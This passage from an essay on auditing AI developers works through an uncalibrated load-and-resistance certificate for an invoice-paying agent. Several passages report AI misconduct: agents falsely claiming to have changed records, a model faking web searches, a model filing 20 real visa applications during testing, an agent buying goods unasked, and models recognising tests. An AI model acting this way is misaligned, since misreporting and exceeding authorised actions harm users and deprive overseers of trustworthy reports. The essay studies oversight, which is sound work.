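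Outside access widened on 15 October, when Anthropic announced that six METR staff would be able to use almost the same internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic also gave up any veto over publication of their risk analyses. It kept the right to redact confidential information, and used it heavily in METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of which evidence it could and could not discuss. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them.

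Giving the auditor better access does not make the verdict easier for anyone else to check. Anthropic has a reasonable motive for withholding the evidence, which could help competitors move faster, but the reader has to trust METR's judgment on the points where experts could disagree. A second auditor with the same access would help. The ammonia teams learned how much they disagreed only because seven of them did the same work.

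Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside, that METR is too small for the task, and that any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. Gyges also rejects a comparison by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks.

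METR's reviews are some evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic, because they criticise the company's arguments openly and in detail. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can publish a finding but cannot stop a release. A bank supervisor, by contrast, has legal authority, and a German building authority can withhold permission until the checking engineer is satisfied.

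METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. An auditor who applies one method to several developers can more easily notice when one supplies weaker evidence than the others.

Stronger legal powers would not settle what the auditor should verify. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies do not make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring that risk. Cotra wants companies to publish the evidence itself, because standards cannot develop from judgments that outsiders cannot examine.

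Cotra's objection applies fully to a claim such as "unknown severe misalignment is very unlikely", but much less to the claim that an agent cannot send more than €100,000 a day. An auditor can test the payment limit by reading the gateway's code, requesting a payment that would exceed the cap, and looking for other routes to the money, without having to determine whether the model is misaligned.

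## A certificate for an AI agent built from load and resistance factors

A certifier could adapt the load and resistance factors of structural codes to the invoice agent. The example below shows how such a certificate would work and which parts an outsider could check. Its numbers are illustrative and uncalibrated, so no company should use them to approve a real agent.

### The calculation

Suppose a small company expects its agent to make 2,000 payments a year. The company most wants to avoid a wrong irreversible payment, meaning one that goes to a party not owed the money and that the bank cannot recall. The certifier runs the agent on 30,000 test invoices and finds no such payment. The zero-failure rule then gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000, at 95% confidence.

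The agent passes if

exposure factor × expected payments × upper bound / evidence factor ≤ limit × consequence factor

The exposure factor is 1.6, in case the company has a busier year than it expects. The evidence factor is 0.5 if the certifier understands the conditions of use about as well as usual, and 0.3 if it understands them poorly. The limit is one wrong payment a year, and a consequence factor of 0.9 tightens it because the company cannot recover the money. Canada's bridge code similarly adjusts foundation design for how well the designer understands the site and how serious a failure would be.

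With an evidence factor of 0.5, the left side is

1.6 × 2,000 × (1/10,000) / 0.5 = 0.64

The right side is 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, so the agent passes. With an evidence factor of 0.3, the left side rises to 1.07, and the agent fails with the same test results.

The rule can also be written in terms of load and resistance. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the agent can make 10,000 payments before the expected number of wrong ones reaches the limit of one. Its resistance is therefore 10,000 payments, which the factors reduce to 0.5 × 0.9 × 10,000 = 4,500. The load is 1.6 × 2,000 = 3,200 payments. Counting both in payments gives them a common unit, which a forger's skill and an agent's resistance to forgery lack, but it treats every payment as equally difficult.

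Two of the factors are also used in structural and geotechnical design. American designers multiply live loads by 1.6, and Canadian designers multiply the resistance of a typical shallow foundation by 0.5. Nothing supports using either number as a factor for payments.

The figure of 0.64 is also not a forecast of wrong payments. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 43,000 would have an even chance of completing the test without a failure, so the upper bound is already cautious, like the characteristic value of a load.

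### Who sets each number

| Number | Who sets it | What an auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound, 1 in 10,000 | The tester, from the results | The arithmetic, the test log and whether the trials were independent |
| Expected payments, 2,000 | The company | Past payment records |
| Exposure factor, 1.6 | A standards committee | The published table |
| Evidence factor, 0.5 or 0.3 | The committee sets the values and an independent assessor chooses between them | The reasons for the choice |
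| Limit, one a year | The company and its insurer, or a regulator if others bear the loss | That somebody fixed it before the test |
| Consequence factor, 0.9 | The committee | Whether the bank can really not recall the payments |

Under Levy and Perl's scheme, the developer does not set the permitted failure rate. An outsider should also choose the evidence factor, since the verdict here depends on it. The committee could make that choice easier to audit by tying it to facts, for example by allowing a factor of 0.5 only if the test invoices come from the company's last twelve months and the agent uses the same tools in the test as at work.

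The formula also has a loophole, because a vendor can make up for poor evidence by running more trials of the same kind. With an evidence factor of 0.3, the agent would pass after about 35,600 clean trials instead of 30,000. At one cent per invoice, the extra trials would cost about €56. They would reduce the sampling error but would not make the test any more like real use. The committee could close the loophole by refusing to credit a bound below 1 in 10,000 when the evidence is poor. The company could then still use the agent for less work, up to 1,687 expected payments a year.

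### Separate factors for genuine and forged invoices

The main advantage of separate load factors is that they treat predictable and unpredictable loads differently, which a single exposure factor cannot do. The number of genuine invoices changes slowly, but a criminal can multiply the number of forgeries overnight.

Suppose the company expects 1,990 genuine invoices and 10 forgeries a year. A committee might set a factor of 1.2 for the genuine invoices and 5 for the forgeries. If the agent handles 30,000 genuine test invoices and 3,000 forged ones without a wrong payment, the bounds are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the result is

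(1.2 × 1,990 / 10,000 + 5 × 10 / 1,000) / 0.5 = 0.58

This result passes. With only 300 forged test invoices, the bound for forgeries would be 1 in 100 and the result would be 1.48, which clearly fails. The calculation therefore shows the vendor which tests matter most. Levy and Perl's risk budget also weights each condition by how often it occurs, but has no multiplier to allow for errors in the estimated frequency.

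### Rules outside the calculation

In a sum, a good result for one item can offset a bad result for another. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% can still have a good average. They treat any worsening in safety as a breach of a hard constraint. The invoice certificate needs similar rules that apply whatever the sum is.

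One is a payment cap that the agent cannot change. The sum counts a wrong payment of €50 the same as one of €5,000, so it does not limit the amount lost. If payments average €400, the agent sends about €3,200 each working day, and a gateway could stop it at €10,000. The company does not have to run the gateway itself. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes power in business payments shifting towards those who decide what the software may do. A network that handled payments for many companies might also detect the same forgery reaching all of them on one day.

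The certificate also needs monitoring with planned responses, as in the observational method for foundations. If the true failure rate were 1 in 10,000, the company would have an 18% chance of at least one wrong payment in a year, but less than a 2% chance of two or more. A sensible plan might therefore be to send every payment to the accountant after one wrong payment, until somebody finds the cause, and to withdraw the certificate after a second. Levy and Perl propose a monitor that switches a system to a safe fallback when conditions fall outside those it was certified for. Such a monitor could send an invoice in an unfamiliar currency straight to the accountant.

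Because a wrong payment is irreversible, the company also has to look for earlier signs of trouble, such as requests that the gateway refused. The payment log is not enough, because an agent that falsely reports paying a supplier leaves no suspicious payment in it. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) tested agents on office work and found that the most common failure was falsely claiming to have changed a record, which occurred in 290 of the 918 runs with violations.

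Finally, the certificate expires when the model or a tool changes. Levy and Perl would test the updated system against the same failure limit and over the same domain, so that a vendor can't relax either between versions. Running 30,000 invoices again would cost €300 at a cent each, though writing new ones the developer hasn't seen would cost more.

### What calibration would need

An evidence factor of 0.5 covers a failure rate in use up to twice the tested bound, and a factor of 0.3 covers one up to 3.3 times the bound. To replace these guesses, a committee would need three kinds of data:

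- Shared incident records, with a common definition of a wrong payment and enough detail to find the cause. They should include near misses, such as a forgery that only the accountant caught.
- Exposure counts, meaning how many payments each agent made in the same period, including those that went well.
- Repeated comparisons of test results with results in use, for many agents and several versions of each.

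At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a small company making 2,000 payments a year would expect one wrong payment every five years, which is too few to estimate the rate. If 500 such companies pooled a year of records, they would have a million payments and about 100 wrong ones, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. If all 500 used the same model, their failures would not be independent and the estimate would be much less certain.

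### Incident and exposure records in 2026

A committee could not calibrate a payment factor with public incident records. The numbering in the AI Incident Database had reached almost 1,700 by September 2026, but Incident 1697 concerns a police officer who used a licence-plate system to track people, so it does not help estimate how often agents make mistakes. The database also relies on media reports and so probably undercounts incidents, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adds that such databases do not systematically record what investigators need to identify causes, such as an agent's written reasoning.

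Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* reports that incidents in another database, kept by the OECD, rose by almost 50% between April and October 2025. It also mentions an agent that bought eggs when the user had only asked it to check prices. A count like the OECD's cannot show whether agents are getting worse. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a count depends on how much AI is used and how readily people report incidents, as well as on the rate of harm.

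They illustrate this with American chatbot users who sought support about suicide or self-harm. They roughly estimate that harmful or inadequate responses rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. Because these conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million, the rate of such responses fell from 60% to about 33%.

Legal reporting duties cover much larger harms than a lost payment. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and from the start of 2027 New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, find that no case of an agent breaking out of its test environment has yet clearly met the states' definition. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends extending the rules to near misses and to incidents during training, testing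 and internal use. Even with that change, the reports might not reach a committee. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither the Californian nor the New York law requires anyone to publish them.

A federal process is at an early stage. In October 2026, a White House task force put an official in charge of designing it, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Hoefer also describes an incident that Anthropic reported itself. During testing, a practice copy of a government form failed to load, so a model found the real form and submitted it. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in all. A calibration committee would want many such reports because they show how tests go wrong as well as how agents go wrong.

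The company that builds an invoice agent may not develop advanced models, in which case the state laws would not cover it. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) call for independent reporting on open models and agents, and point out that many available agent tools support finance and business operations.

Exposure data are scarcer still. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its AI agent tool calls are to do with software engineering* reports that finance accounts for only a few per cent of agents' tool calls through Anthropic's public API. Without the total number of calls, that percentage cannot supply the denominator of a failure rate. Each company can count its own payments, but no public source gives the combined total.

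### Comparisons of tests with use

The nearest thing to calibration data comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply from each and had the new model write a replacement. They counted the misbehaviour in these replies, used the count to forecast the rate of misbehaviour after release, and later compared the forecast with the actual rate.

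Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, a 21-fold error. Most of the largest errors arose because the simulated environment differed from the real one. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

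These results suggest that the choice of evidence factor should depend heavily on how closely the test reproduces the agent's surroundings. A factor of 0.4 would cover a 2.5-fold underestimate, and the invoice agent would still pass with a result of 0.8. If the underestimate were 21-fold, the factor would have to be about 0.05, and the agent would fail with a result above 6. But both underestimates come from a single developer and concern chatbot conversations, not payments.

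A much simpler forecast, which assumed that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one, did about as well overall. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, and the simpler forecast was at least as accurate in the other 9. The simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. When a certificate expires, the old version's record in use is therefore still worth keeping as evidence about the new version.

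### No accepted agents to copy

The American committee of 1980 calibrated its factors to beams that had served well for decades, but no comparable set of agents exists. A company can partly make up for this by using the error rate of the people who did the work before. If its clerks sent one irreversible payment to the wrong party every two years, it could set the limit at 0.5 a year instead of 1. The agent would then fail even with the more favorable evidence factor of 0.9, because 0.64 is above 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

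The clerks' record can help set the limit but not the evidence factor, because it doesn't show how an agent's tests differ from its work. A committee could start with low factors and short certificates, then raise the factors as records accumulate. Critics can reply that models change within months, so the records will always describe agents that nobody uses any more. The best answer is to calibrate the test method instead of the agent. If a method has predicted the failure rates of several successive versions to within a factor of three, there is some reason to trust it for the next version. Williams and colleagues' comparisons cover only a few releases, all from the same series.

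### False precision

The pass depends on whether the evidence factor is 0.5 or 0.3, and that choice rests on no data, even though the result of 0.64 looks like a measurement. It would be better to publish the evidence factor at which the verdict changes, 0.32/0.9 or about 0.36, than to publish only "pass", which would hide the problem. The certificate could then state that the agent passes unless its failure rate in use is more than 2.8 times the tested bound. A buyer who knows how the vendor ran the test can dispute that statement more easily than a bare score.

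The definition of failure can also change the measured failure rate. In the enterprise benchmark, new rulings on what counted as a violation raised Claude Opus 5.5's violation rate from 17% to 22%. The certifier therefore has to write down what counts as a wrong payment before running the test, and the auditor has to see the date on which that definition was written.

### Tests that differ from use

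The same benchmark gives a stronger reason for doubt, because models that never failed on refunds or patient-record tickets often failed when the work involved confidential fields or documents planted to mislead them. Claude Opus 5.5 showed the reverse pattern. No plausible evidence factor can make a refund test measure how a model handles forged invoices, so the certificate has to name the kind of work it covers and be based on tests of that work.

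An agent may recognise a test even when it contains the right kind of work. When Williams and colleagues had a model sort transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for their simulated conversations was much closer to that for real ones. For coding agents, the simulation improved greatly when the simulator had the original records and the right version of the code. A model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A certifier could likewise replay last year's invoices to the new agent with a simulated bank.

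Replaying old invoices cannot show how the agent will respond to a forgery nobody has tried yet. Khlaaf's objection that software failures are systematic applies here too, and multiplying the rate measured in testing by two or three does not address it. The cap does limit the loss, so it has to be kept separate from the calculation.

### Where the format stops applying

The format requires a task that an agent repeats often, with failures that people can count and a limited loss from each one. Besides invoices, refunds and routine bookings might qualify. The work of an agent with broad access to a company's computers does not, because its next task may have little in common with the previous thousand.

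This method cannot certify an agent against catastrophic harm, for a different reason. Suppose the same agent could cause a disaster, and a regulator limited the chance to one in a million per year. With the same factors, the certifier would need about 21 billion clean trials, which would cost €213 million. Each trial would also have to give the agent a realistic opportunity to cause the disaster. Nobody knows how many such opportunities arise in a year of work, so both the load and the resistance are unknown. If the certifier invented values for both, no auditor could check the result. For these harms, the certifier has to rely on denying the agent the dangerous access, or refuse the certificate.

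The calculation also leaves out the risk that copies of one model fail together. To cover it, a regulator would need a separate daily limit on the total all copies can pay out, and someone with the power to stop them all.

Finally, the certificate covers only what it defines as failure. Khlaaf warns against treating a system as safe because it does what its makers intend. If the company instructs the agent to pay small suppliers as late as the law allows, the agent can drive one of them out of business while making every payment correctly.
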